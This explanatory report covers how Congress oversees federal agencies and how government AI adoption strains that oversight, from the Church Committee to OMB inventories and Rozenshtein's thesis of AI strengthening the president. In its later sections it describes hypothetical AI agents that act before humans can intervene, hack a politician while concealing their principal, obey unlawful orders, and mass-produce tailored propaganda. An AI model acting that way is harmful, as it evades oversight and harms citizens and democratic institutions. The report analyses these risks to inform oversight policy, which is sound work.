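# Congressional Oversight of an Executive Branch That Runs on AI

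## How does Congress oversee federal agencies?

Through oversight, Congress finds out how the executive branch (the president, the departments and agencies under the president, and the military) carries out the law. Congress passes laws and approves spending, but agencies carry out those laws and spend the money mostly out of public view. The Constitution doesn't mention oversight, but the Supreme Court treats the power to investigate as part of the power to legislate, because Congress needs to know about the government to write sensible laws for it. The House was already using that power in 1792, when it set up a committee to investigate how General Arthur St. Clair had lost a battle, and nearly 700 soldiers, to a coalition of Native American tribes. According to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook that Congress's in-house Congressional Research Service keeps for members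 and their aides, President Washington decided that he could withhold papers whose release would hurt the public, but he gave the House the papers for this investigation.

Throughout that history, people did the agencies' work. Agencies have now begun to hand some of it to AI systems, and nobody designed the tools of oversight for that. Knowing what those tools are and what they depend on helps show how they might fail.

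### The formal tools

Committees do most of the oversight. The House and the Senate each divide oversight of the government among standing committees by subject, and each also has one committee that can investigate almost anything.

Garvey and Stiff (2023), in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, point out that Congress's strongest oversight tools require a new law. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A president therefore usually has a say in whether Congress tightens control over the executive branch. Most of what a chamber or committee can do alone is persuasion. The main exceptions are subpoenas, the Senate's votes on nominees and treaties, and impeachment.

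Congress passes laws that create an agency, determine who heads it, list its powers and set the steps it must follow before it acts. Congress can also require an agency to report to it. The first Treasury secretary had to do so in 1789, and agencies now produce thousands of written reports for Congress, some on a fixed schedule and others after a particular event. Some laws go further and require the executive branch to announce what it plans to do and then wait. A 2015 law, for example, required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran and leave sanctions in place while Congress reviewed it.

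Congress uses annual funding decisions to oversee agencies. The Treasury cannot pay out money without an appropriation made by law, so every year subcommittees of the two appropriations committees question agency heads about past performance and next year's plans. The resulting acts set the amount, the purpose and the deadline for spending it. They can also prohibit specific uses of the money. The 2022 act, for example, denied funds for first-class travel that broke federal travel rules. The committees put further instructions in the reports that accompany the bills. These instructions have no legal force, but an agency that ignores them has to face the same committee the next year. Only about a third of federal spending goes through this annual process, and other committees oversee the rest.

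The president nominates senior officials, and the Senate decides whether to confirm them. Before the vote, a committee questions the nominee, and senators use the hearing to get commitments they can bring up again once the nominee is in office.

Hearings are the part of oversight that the public sees. Officials testify, often under oath, and lying to Congress is a crime. Many committees can also take depositions, which are sworn interviews that staff conduct in private. A witness may speak more freely there than on camera.

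A document request often starts as a phone call or a letter, and agencies comply with many requests at least in part. If an agency doesn't comply, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce papers or testify. Most House chairs can do this alone. In the Senate, only one committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the senior minority member's consent. Subpoenas are hard to enforce. A chamber can refer an official who defies one for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutors work for the executive branch. It can also seek a court order. Either way, presidents claim a privilege to withhold some material. The last resort is impeachment, and the Senate has convicted eight people in its history, all judges.

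Two kinds of watchdog carry out investigations that members of Congress have no time to do themselves. One is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. Congress set it up in 1921, independent of the executive departments, to investigate how agencies receive and spend public money. Its auditors now also check whether programmes achieve what the law intended, whether agencies' internal controls work and whether agencies follow the rules. GAO has a statutory right to agency records and can sue for them. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. Most GAO reports begin with a request from Congress or a requirement in law.

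An inspector general works inside an agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. A 1978 law created the first twelve of these offices, and there are now more than 70. Inspectors general can read their agency's records directly, subpoena documents, take complaints from staff whose names they protect, and for the most part choose their own investigations. They report twice a year. When an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head has seven days to pass the report to Congress. Inspectors general cannot fix problems themselves. The president can dismiss those who are presidential appointees, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons.

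### Where the leads come from

A subpoena is useful only if Congress knows what to ask for, and it learns much of that informally. The Congressional Research Service rates contacts between committee staff and officials at every level of an agency among Congress's most effective oversight techniques.

Some employees go further and report wrongdoing, and Congress has protected their ability to do so for more than a century. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft had forbidden civil servants to communicate directly with Congress, but a 1912 law guaranteed their right to do so. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars agencies from punishing an employee who discloses lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. A separate law sets out how intelligence staff can make complaints that involve classified information. Congress has also denied a salary to any official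 who stops a colleague from talking to it.

Other insiders go to a reporter. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, credits insiders who spoke up in various ways with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

Congress also learns about problems at agencies from constituents' complaints. People whose benefit payments go missing, for example, write to their representative, whose staff follow up with the agency. Congress calls this casework, and it can give early warning that a programme has gone wrong.

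### Patrols and alarms

Congress can use these tools in two ways, which are still known by the names McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) gave them in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In police-patrol oversight, Congress samples what agencies do on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. The annual budget hearing is an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions and complain about them, and it responds when they do. For example, in 2014 CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care at veterans' facilities, and deaths among the people waiting. Congress then investigated and passed a law.

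In 1946, Congress passed a law directing its committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their charge. In practice, it has tended to wait for others to raise problems rather than monitor agencies routinely. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) repeats the political scientist Morris Fiorina's explanation from the 1980s that routine monitoring takes time and effort and wins few votes, whereas a scandal makes headlines.

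There is a decent case for relying on alarms, because Congress cannot watch millions of employees and contractors, and the people who deal with an agency every day will often notice trouble before a subcommittee does. But alarms work only if someone near the trouble notices it and is willing to report it.

### The Church Committee

The Senate's Church Committee, named for its chairman, Frank Church of Idaho, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its history shows how much public outcry it can take to get Congress to act.

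Congressional patrols had failed by then. In 1973 James Schlesinger, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), offered to brief John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, on a major operation. According to *Church Committee Created*, a page of Senate history, Stennis told him to go ahead but said, "I don't want to know." Church concluded that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog," according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

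The first alarm came in January 1970, when Christopher Pyle, a former captain in the Army's Intelligence Command, published a magazine article on the military's domestic spying. The Army denied it, as The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* recounts, but members of both parties demanded an inquiry, and Senator Sam Ervin opened hearings in February 1971. Three former Army intelligence agents testified, and Ervin later put their statements into the Congressional Record.

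In May 1973, after learning that the CIA had helped two of the Watergate burglars, both former officers of the agency, Schlesinger ordered senior officials to report anything, past or present, that might fall outside the CIA's legal authority. *The CIA's Family Jewels* (Blanton, 2007) describes the resulting 693-page loose-leaf notebook of memos, which covered wiretaps on journalists, opened mail and assassination plots. The public learned of the matter on 22 December 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had been spying on the antiwar movement. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create Church's committee.

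The Church Committee had a mandate, a staff and a promise of cooperation from President Ford, but it struggled to learn what the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been doing. *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes repeated failed attempts to find leads. L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old staff lawyer, was assigned to investigate the agency. Congress's researchers could give him only one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees that funded NSA each had only one aide cleared to know about it, and neither aide had heard of any problems. Retired NSA employees complained to him about parking spaces. The agency's director arranged briefings, from which Snider learned a good deal about NSA's mission but got no leads to investigate.

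The break came in May 1975, when a presidential commission gave the committee a copy of the CIA memos. Buried in them were two references to NSA, one to an office in New York where the agency copied telegrams. Snider asked NSA about this and waited weeks. He then sent written questions signed by Church, and NSA answered that the subject was too sensitive for anyone but Church and his vice-chairman. After part of the story leaked to the New York Times in August, NSA wanted to give its own side and sent a man to brief Snider. The man did not know how the programme had begun or who had approved it. He thought the only living person who would know the whole story was Louis Tordella, NSA's recently retired deputy director. Snider visited Tordella at home on a Sunday in September, and Tordella talked into the evening.

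Under the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams, including those of American citizens, since the Second World War. One lower-level manager had run it from 1952 until he retired in 1970, and Tordella said that he himself sometimes went years without hearing about it.

SHAMROCK should temper any nostalgia for the human bureaucracy. Couriers, company executives and, by Tordella's account, many NSA employees knew that the program existed and could have leaked it. It still stayed secret for about thirty years, and no word of trouble had reached the aides who handled NSA's budget.

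The committee reported in April 1976. By then it had interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, with a staff of 150 at its peak, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required the agencies to get warrants from a special court for surveillance inside the United States. Maranzani, writing for the History Channel's website, gives the votes as 246 to 128 in the House and 95 to 1 in the Senate. President Carter signed the act on 25 October, almost nine years after Pyle's article.

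The reform drew on the actions of a former captain, three former agents, a CIA director alarmed by Watergate, the officials who wrote down what they knew, at least one leaker and a retired man who agreed to talk. Nobody can say that the law would have failed without any one of them. But by Snider's account, the NSA part of the inquiry was making no progress until the memos arrived, and it stalled again until the leak.

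### When software does the work

Executive branch AI means the AI systems that federal departments and agencies, the military or the White House use to do government work. Lawfare uses "ExecAI" for short, referring to the most advanced systems, but the term also covers simpler programs, such as one that sorts benefit claims. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot can explain the rules for a disability claim, but an agent could also open the file, request the missing medical record, draft the decision and send it.

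If AI agents had run SHAMROCK, there would have been no courier taking the train to New York, no manager spending eighteen years on the job, and no retired deputy director for Snider to visit. There might have been a complete record of every telegram the system read, provided that somebody had chosen to keep one and a committee could obtain it. The question for each of Congress's tools, from the budget hearing to the anonymous phone call, is how much it depends on humans doing the work.

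## How much AI do federal agencies use, and what can Congress see of it?

Every year civilian agencies list what they use AI for, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes a combined list, which is the broadest public record of executive branch AI. The 2025 list, which OMB last updated on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

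### What the numbers measure

The list has grown quickly, but estimates of the rate differ because sources use different counts for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth since 2024 and a total five times that of 2023. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 uses for 2024, which is consistent with the Brookings figure. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 and reports one-year growth of 105%.

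Some of the growth is just fuller reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase from either starting point. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started to list research projects it used to leave out, and had not greatly changed how it used AI.

About half of the entries, 1,818, describe systems that agencies are using or trying out, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the others are still in development. Five agencies account for more than half of the list: the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA, and the departments of Veterans Affairs (VA), Energy and Justice. Eleven small agencies together reported 60 uses. At Justice, more than half of the entries support law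 enforcement.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a small trial counts as one entry and so can a system that thousands of people use every day. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

None of these totals separates AI agents from chatbots and simpler programs, and the other evidence on agents is thin. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) mentions the administration's Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up scientific research with a national AI platform and AI agents. There are also signs that people are checking less of what AI does. In October 2026, a technology official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, *Keeping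 a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

### The argument over speed

The Trump administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster. When the White House (2025) announced new rules for federal AI, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said that agencies had fallen behind, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." *Congress hears of rewards, security risks of government use of AI* (Gross, 2025) reports a similar complaint from Bhavin Shah, whose company Moveworks sells AI tools to governments. He told a House committee that the company had spent three and a half years and $8.5 million getting federal security approval.

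The administration can cite results. The agency that runs Medicare receives four to five million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. It now runs about 250 AI models daily to flag suspicious bills, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). The agency reports that fraud prevention returned $14 for every dollar spent in 2024, though that figure isn't limited to AI. At the VA, an automated system helped cut average claim processing time from 141 days to 81.

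Critics say that agencies are harming the public by using AI to work faster. In *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee*, the research institute Data & Society said that agencies were already using untested AI to fire civil servants and deny benefits, and that people harmed by it had no recourse. The VA's own figures partly support the critics. It reported 94% accuracy on individual issues but only 83% on whole claims, so about one claim in six contained an error. Those figures don't show whether AI made decisions better or worse, because they don't include the VA's accuracy before it used AI.

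### How a use gets onto the list

President Trump first ordered agencies to keep these inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains its inventory, and OMB sets the questions.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists twenty common uses of commercial software, such as sorting email, summarising a long report or writing code. An agency only has to certify that it has these uses. The list includes first drafts of documents, although drafting is much of the work in any policy office. Any other use needs its own entry, whether the agency built or bought the system, and so does a listed use that counts as high-impact. Agencies had to send their entries to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post a public version by 28 January 2026.

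An agency may leave an entry out of the public version if the law allows it to withhold the information, but it may not do so to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. Agencies send the full version to OMB, which told Government Executive that it is the only office they must report to. Unless a committee asks for more, Congress sees only the public version.

An entry gives the system's name, the problem it is meant to solve, the expected benefits, the outputs, the stage of development and the vendor. It also describes the data that went into the system and whether personal information is involved. For a high-impact system in full use, the agency must answer nine more questions about safeguards, most of them by choosing from a menu. No question covers how many cases the system handles, how often it is wrong or what it may do without a person's approval.

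Even so, the list contains information a committee would want. For example, the Administration for Children and Families, part of Health and Human Services, reported two tools that check job descriptions and congressionally funded grants for conflicts with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes.

The list depends on agencies' cooperation. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after the law took effect. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* describes an internal SBA list from 2024 with 21 AI uses. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 they had paused, shut down or never deployed each of them.

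### Who decides what is high-impact

The rules for high-impact AI come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025 and lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets benefits, and hiring or firing federal employees. An agency official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition.

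Agencies did this for 110 entries in 2025, often arguing that the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, said it can be hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

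The Biden rules covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, so the new test could have excluded many systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. So far, the change in wording has removed the label from fewer systems than critics might have feared, although Brookings could check only the entries it could match.

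Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After that, the agency must:

- monitor the system and train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
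- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it, and renew the waiver every year. But M-25-21 also makes this officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and nobody outside the executive branch has to approve the waiver.

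Agencies have complied poorly with the reporting rules. Brookings found that they left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in full use.

### What never reaches the list

The largest gap in the inventories is national security. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. M-25-21 also excludes such systems, which are governed by separate policies. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. The inventories would not include such a use, however serious its effects.

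The list also leaves out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led in early 2025. That February, Musk said his team was using AI to help make decisions about federal workers' jobs. House Oversight Democrats' *Resolution of Inquiry* (2025) cites reports that DOGE also used AI to search sensitive data and make decisions about contracts and payments. Congress has had little chance to check these reports.

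### One entry, read closely

The VA reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including one called "Summarization of Clinical Data." OMB's form calls for the tool's purpose, outputs, vendor and data. If the tool is in full use, the VA must also state whether it tested the tool, assessed its impact and set up an appeal process. An aide to a veterans' committee could use this entry to write a specific request, starting with the impact assessment and the name of the official who signed it.

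The aide would not learn from the form how often a summary leaves out a drug allergy, or how many doctors read the summary instead of the full record. A "yes" to the question about testing doesn't include the test's result. Friedler also noticed that the VA's 2025 inventory had less detail about how it manages risks than its 2024 inventory did.

From October 2025 to February 2026, the VA's inspector general investigated clinical staff's use of two general-purpose AI chat tools, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The VA had no process for identifying medical records that staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them for errors. In interviews, the VA's AI leaders compared the tools to a search engine, and the inspectors found that these leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered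 impractical. The inspector general recommended that the VA evaluate the tools as high-impact, and the VA agreed.

### What GAO found in the rules

GAO's two broad reports on federal AI examine the rules more than the systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It lists 94 current requirements that apply to or affect the whole government, and ten groups, all in the executive branch, with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. OMB declined to meet with GAO's auditors.

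The report catalogued requirements but didn't test whether agencies met each one. Its update on earlier work gives some idea of their compliance. In December 2023, GAO found incomplete and inaccurate AI inventories and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025.

The second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerns privacy. At a three-day meeting in January 2025, GAO asked twelve experts what makes it hard to protect personal information when using AI. From their answers, it picked ten challenges that OMB could reasonably address and compared them with OMB's guidance. The guidance gave direction on improving the workforce's skills and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections, but it did not fully address the other eight challenges. It also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider, such as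 an AI system revealing sensitive details from its underlying data. GAO made two recommendations, asking OMB to fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what works. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

### What Congress has asked for

Members have also tried to learn about the government's use of AI themselves, and on 5 June 2025 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on it. According to the transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican in the chair, praised AI for detecting fraud and said that AI agents were starting to take over paperwork. Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrat present, said that DOGE had reportedly fed Americans' personal information into unvetted AI software. He moved to subpoena Elon Musk, and Republicans blocked the motion by 21 votes to 20.

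The five witnesses were two company founders, two people from think tanks and the security expert Bruce Schneier of Harvard. None ran AI for a federal agency, so the committee could not question anyone who did.

On 4 June 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. There, in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) argued on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that secrecy keeps lawmakers from learning when the government's AI makes mistakes.

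Democrats tried a more direct method with DOGE. In April 2025, Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a resolution of inquiry, a formal request from the House for documents from the president (Government Executive, *Top oversight Dem files resolution to demand answers from DOGE*, 2025). If the House had adopted it, the president would have had 14 days to send unredacted documents about DOGE's AI. This procedure is useful to a minority because members can force a vote of the whole House if the committee doesn't act within 14 legislative days.

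The majority closed that route with a procedural rule under which no day from 29 April to 30 September 2025 would count as a legislative day for this purpose, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP shuts down Democrats’ oversight of Trump*. Democrats on the Rules Committee tried to remove the provision and lost 8 to 2. The Oversight Committee took up Stansbury's resolution on 30 April, but Open States' *HRES 286* (2025) lists no floor vote. The House has since extended the ban until January 2027, according to Washington Examiner's *House extends ban on Democrats forcing oversight votes on Trump administration*.

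Democrats also turned to GAO, which spent 18 months examining DOGE's access to data at six agencies. The audit covered access to computer systems, not AI, but anyone checking what DOGE's AI had read would need the same information. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, and that GAO could not determine how much access they had. The other two, the VA and the Small Business Administration, did not respond to GAO's requests. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and ocean agency, argued that GAO had no authority to audit it at the request of a committee's senior minority member, but GAO rejected that argument.

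GAO learned more where it could see the evidence. At the Treasury, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO read the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025.

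## Why might AI shift power from Congress to the president?

Presidents have always had trouble getting the executive branch to do what they want. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a career general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen." Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, retells the story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) to explain what AI might change. He argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. No one can personally direct nearly three million employees, who may stall, misread an instruction or not know what the president wants. If AI removes those limits, presidents will gain power without any new law from Congress.

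Rozenshtein's title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. The Supreme Court has moved towards that view in cases about firing officials. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make that control possible in practice.

### Five routes to a stronger president

Rozenshtein describes four ways AI could let presidents do more, and a fifth that would tighten their control over how the government acts.

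He begins with emergencies, which give presidents extra legal powers that courts rarely question. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in force when he spoke. He argues that the crises behind emergencies ended in the past, but AI lets foreign enemies find weak points and automate attacks continuously, so the threat might never recede. After an attack on the power grid, for example, a president could order AI systems to monitor network traffic and bank transfers, and leave them running after the attack ended.

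AI could also shift power to the president by making near-total enforcement of the law possible. Agencies can't pursue every violation, and Congress has set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would save them for serious cases. If an AI system caught every visa overstay and drew up the paperwork, the same laws would punish far more people than Congress intended. A president might even argue that the Constitution requires this, citing its requirement that presidents take care that the laws are faithfully executed.

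AI could also help a president dominate public debate. The First Amendment doesn't limit what the government itself says, and AI lets it produce more messages at almost no extra cost. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which the White House sends voters different stories about a congressional investigation, each tailored to the reader's worries. As evidence that such tools exist, he cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies.

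In national security, secrecy already keeps much from Congress, and AI adds systems that even their designers can't fully explain. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination the "double black box." These systems may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene. In Rozenshtein's example, a military AI detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables a foreign country's air defences within three minutes. The president is told afterwards, and the leaders of Congress learn of it from the news. The example only partly supports his thesis, because Congress loses its say over a military attack but the president doesn't make the decision either.

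The fifth route is an AI model of the president's preferences, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT." Engineers would train it on speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions to correct any drift. Agencies would run their memos, draft rules and recommendations through it. Rozenshtein says even a hard-working president has time for perhaps 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on wetland permits or organic food labels. It would also strengthen the other four routes. For example, a president could use it to apply an emergency order across every agency at once.

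Rozenshtein called the lecture a first draft of research with Nicholas Bednar, a colleague at the University of Minnesota. That November he presented a paper with the same title at the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), and its abstract describes the same five mechanisms. LawAI, a research institute, includes the lecture among the selected publications in its profile of Rozenshtein, but lists no joint paper with Bednar. According to the profile, he has joined Anthropic's technical staff.

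### Staff who neither refuse nor leak

In a May 2026 research agenda in Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter extended the argument to AI agents that could do most of a civil servant's job. An official might refuse an unlawful order, they write, because the law protects employees who refuse to break it, because a later president's prosecutors may charge those who comply, or because the order violates the official's own morals. AI agents would have none of these reasons to refuse unless somebody built them in, as proponents of law-following AI suggest. The three scholars expect that agencies will get obedient AI by default.

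They also expect agencies to design AI to protect government secrets, so it won't contact a reporter or a congressional committee. Officials might then give it the work they most want to keep secret.

Courts would have less time to act, too. A judge can order an agency to halt a policy, but if AI agents finish carrying it out before the hearing, the people they harmed can only seek a remedy afterwards, which is hard to get from the federal government. It may also be difficult to prove who was responsible. If an AI agent hacked a rival politician's accounts without revealing whom it worked for, investigators might never trace the hack to an agency.

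Congress can use AI too, but the three scholars expect it to gain less than the executive branch, which has more programmes to run and therefore more uses for AI. The executive branch also has one person in charge, whereas members of Congress disagree with one another and often put their party ahead of their institution. And AI depends on data centres and trained models, which a single authority can control more easily than the skills of millions of workers.

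Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful. He argues that since 1887, new technology has forced agencies to become more sophisticated, which has made them harder for the generalists in courts and Congress to understand. AI could help those generalists once again follow what agencies do.

Both could be right, because Congress's divisions hurt it more in some tasks than in others. Passing a law to restrain the president requires agreement across both chambers, which AI can't supply. But a single committee with good software can read 100,000 documents, if it can get them.

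### What the South Korean officers did

AI might remove the chance that people will refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites a recent example of such refusal, saying that various commanders in South Korea's military refused orders in 2024 and "probably prevented a greater catastrophe." Court cases since then support a narrower claim.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to demand that he lift it. A Seoul court later found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026). The court sentenced him to life in prison.

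*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what some officers did that night. Special forces helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to enter Seoul's airspace. The first request came at 22:46, and he refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and lawmakers voted to lift martial law at 01:02.

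Others refused to help with different parts of the plan. When the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, all seven members of his legal office, including Colonel Yoon Bi-na, objected. President Yoon telephoned the deputy head of the intelligence service and told him to help arrest politicians, but he did not. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but would not locate the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received.

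The generals above them mostly obeyed. In September 2026 a court sentenced five former commanders, including Yeo, to between nine and 18 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). A month earlier it had sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, a special forces commander, to 12 years. He was accused of leading troops who broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026).

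People can also easily claim afterwards that they resisted. In December 2024, Lee Jin-woo, who led the command responsible for defending the capital, told opposition lawmakers that he had not repeated the order to remove members after his subordinates said they couldn't carry it out (The Korea Times, 2024). He was one of the five commanders sentenced in 2026, and got 15 years.

The courts have yet to settle the best-known case. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said he told his troops to wait at a bridge instead of crossing to the Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Commend 11 Service Members* reports that the Defence Ministry chose him and Kim Moon-sang for the same medal in September 2025. But a special prosecutor later charged Cho with taking part in the insurrection, according to the same newspaper's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. An earlier special prosecutor had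 declined to charge him, judging that he responded passively or refused. Prosecutors now say he sent other troops into the Assembly grounds, and they suspect he changed his position only after the lawmakers had voted, according to OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*. Cho denies the charges, and his trial opened in November 2026.

Soldiers can be punished for refusing an order even when it was illegal. South Korea's defence ministry suspended a counterintelligence colonel for two months because he delayed his deployment instead of going to his assigned site, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's Defence Ministry punishes generals tied to Dec 3 martial law*. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* describes a proposal to give soldiers a legal right to refuse clearly illegal orders. Opposition lawmakers fear that soldiers could abuse this right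 and disrupt the chain of command.

Citizens and lawmakers, as well as soldiers, stopped Yoon. *South Korea punishes former president who thought he could unravel democracy* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes hundreds of citizens at the gates, people piling furniture against the doors, and lawmakers pushing past troops to reach the chamber. All 190 lawmakers who got there voted to end martial law, including several from Yoon's party. Yoon lifted it about three hours later.

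The refusals that mattered most came from officers in the middle of the hierarchy, and they worked because lawmakers used the delay they caused. The effect of replacing those officers with AI would have depended on the job. Kim refused the helicopters because nobody had given a clear purpose for the flight, and a program applying the same rule would have refused them too, until somebody with authority changed the rule. AI with access to phone and camera data could locate the people on the police chief's list, but breaking down the Assembly's doors still took soldiers.

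### How much could a president do with today's AI?

Rozenshtein says that all five mechanisms are possible with current tools or will be within a few years. This claim is more convincing for some mechanisms than for others.

Presidents don't need government AI to use emergency powers. They accumulated those 40-odd emergencies without it, so AI would at most speed up an old trend.

Near-total enforcement is partly possible now. Software can match visa records and flag everyone who has overstayed, but the government still needs officers to find them and judges to hear their cases. A president could get closer to total enforcement where a computer can impose the penalty, for example by issuing a fine or stopping a benefit.

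Current systems can also produce personalised messages in any quantity. But Rozenshtein's scenario depends on voters believing them, which is less certain, and on social media companies agreeing to bury news of the hearings.

Rozenshtein offers a real case as a first step towards the preference model. In early 2025 DOGE asked federal employees to list their week's accomplishments, and he says it used Llama 2, a freely available Meta model, to judge whether their work was essential. But he told Goldsmith that December, in the interview *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

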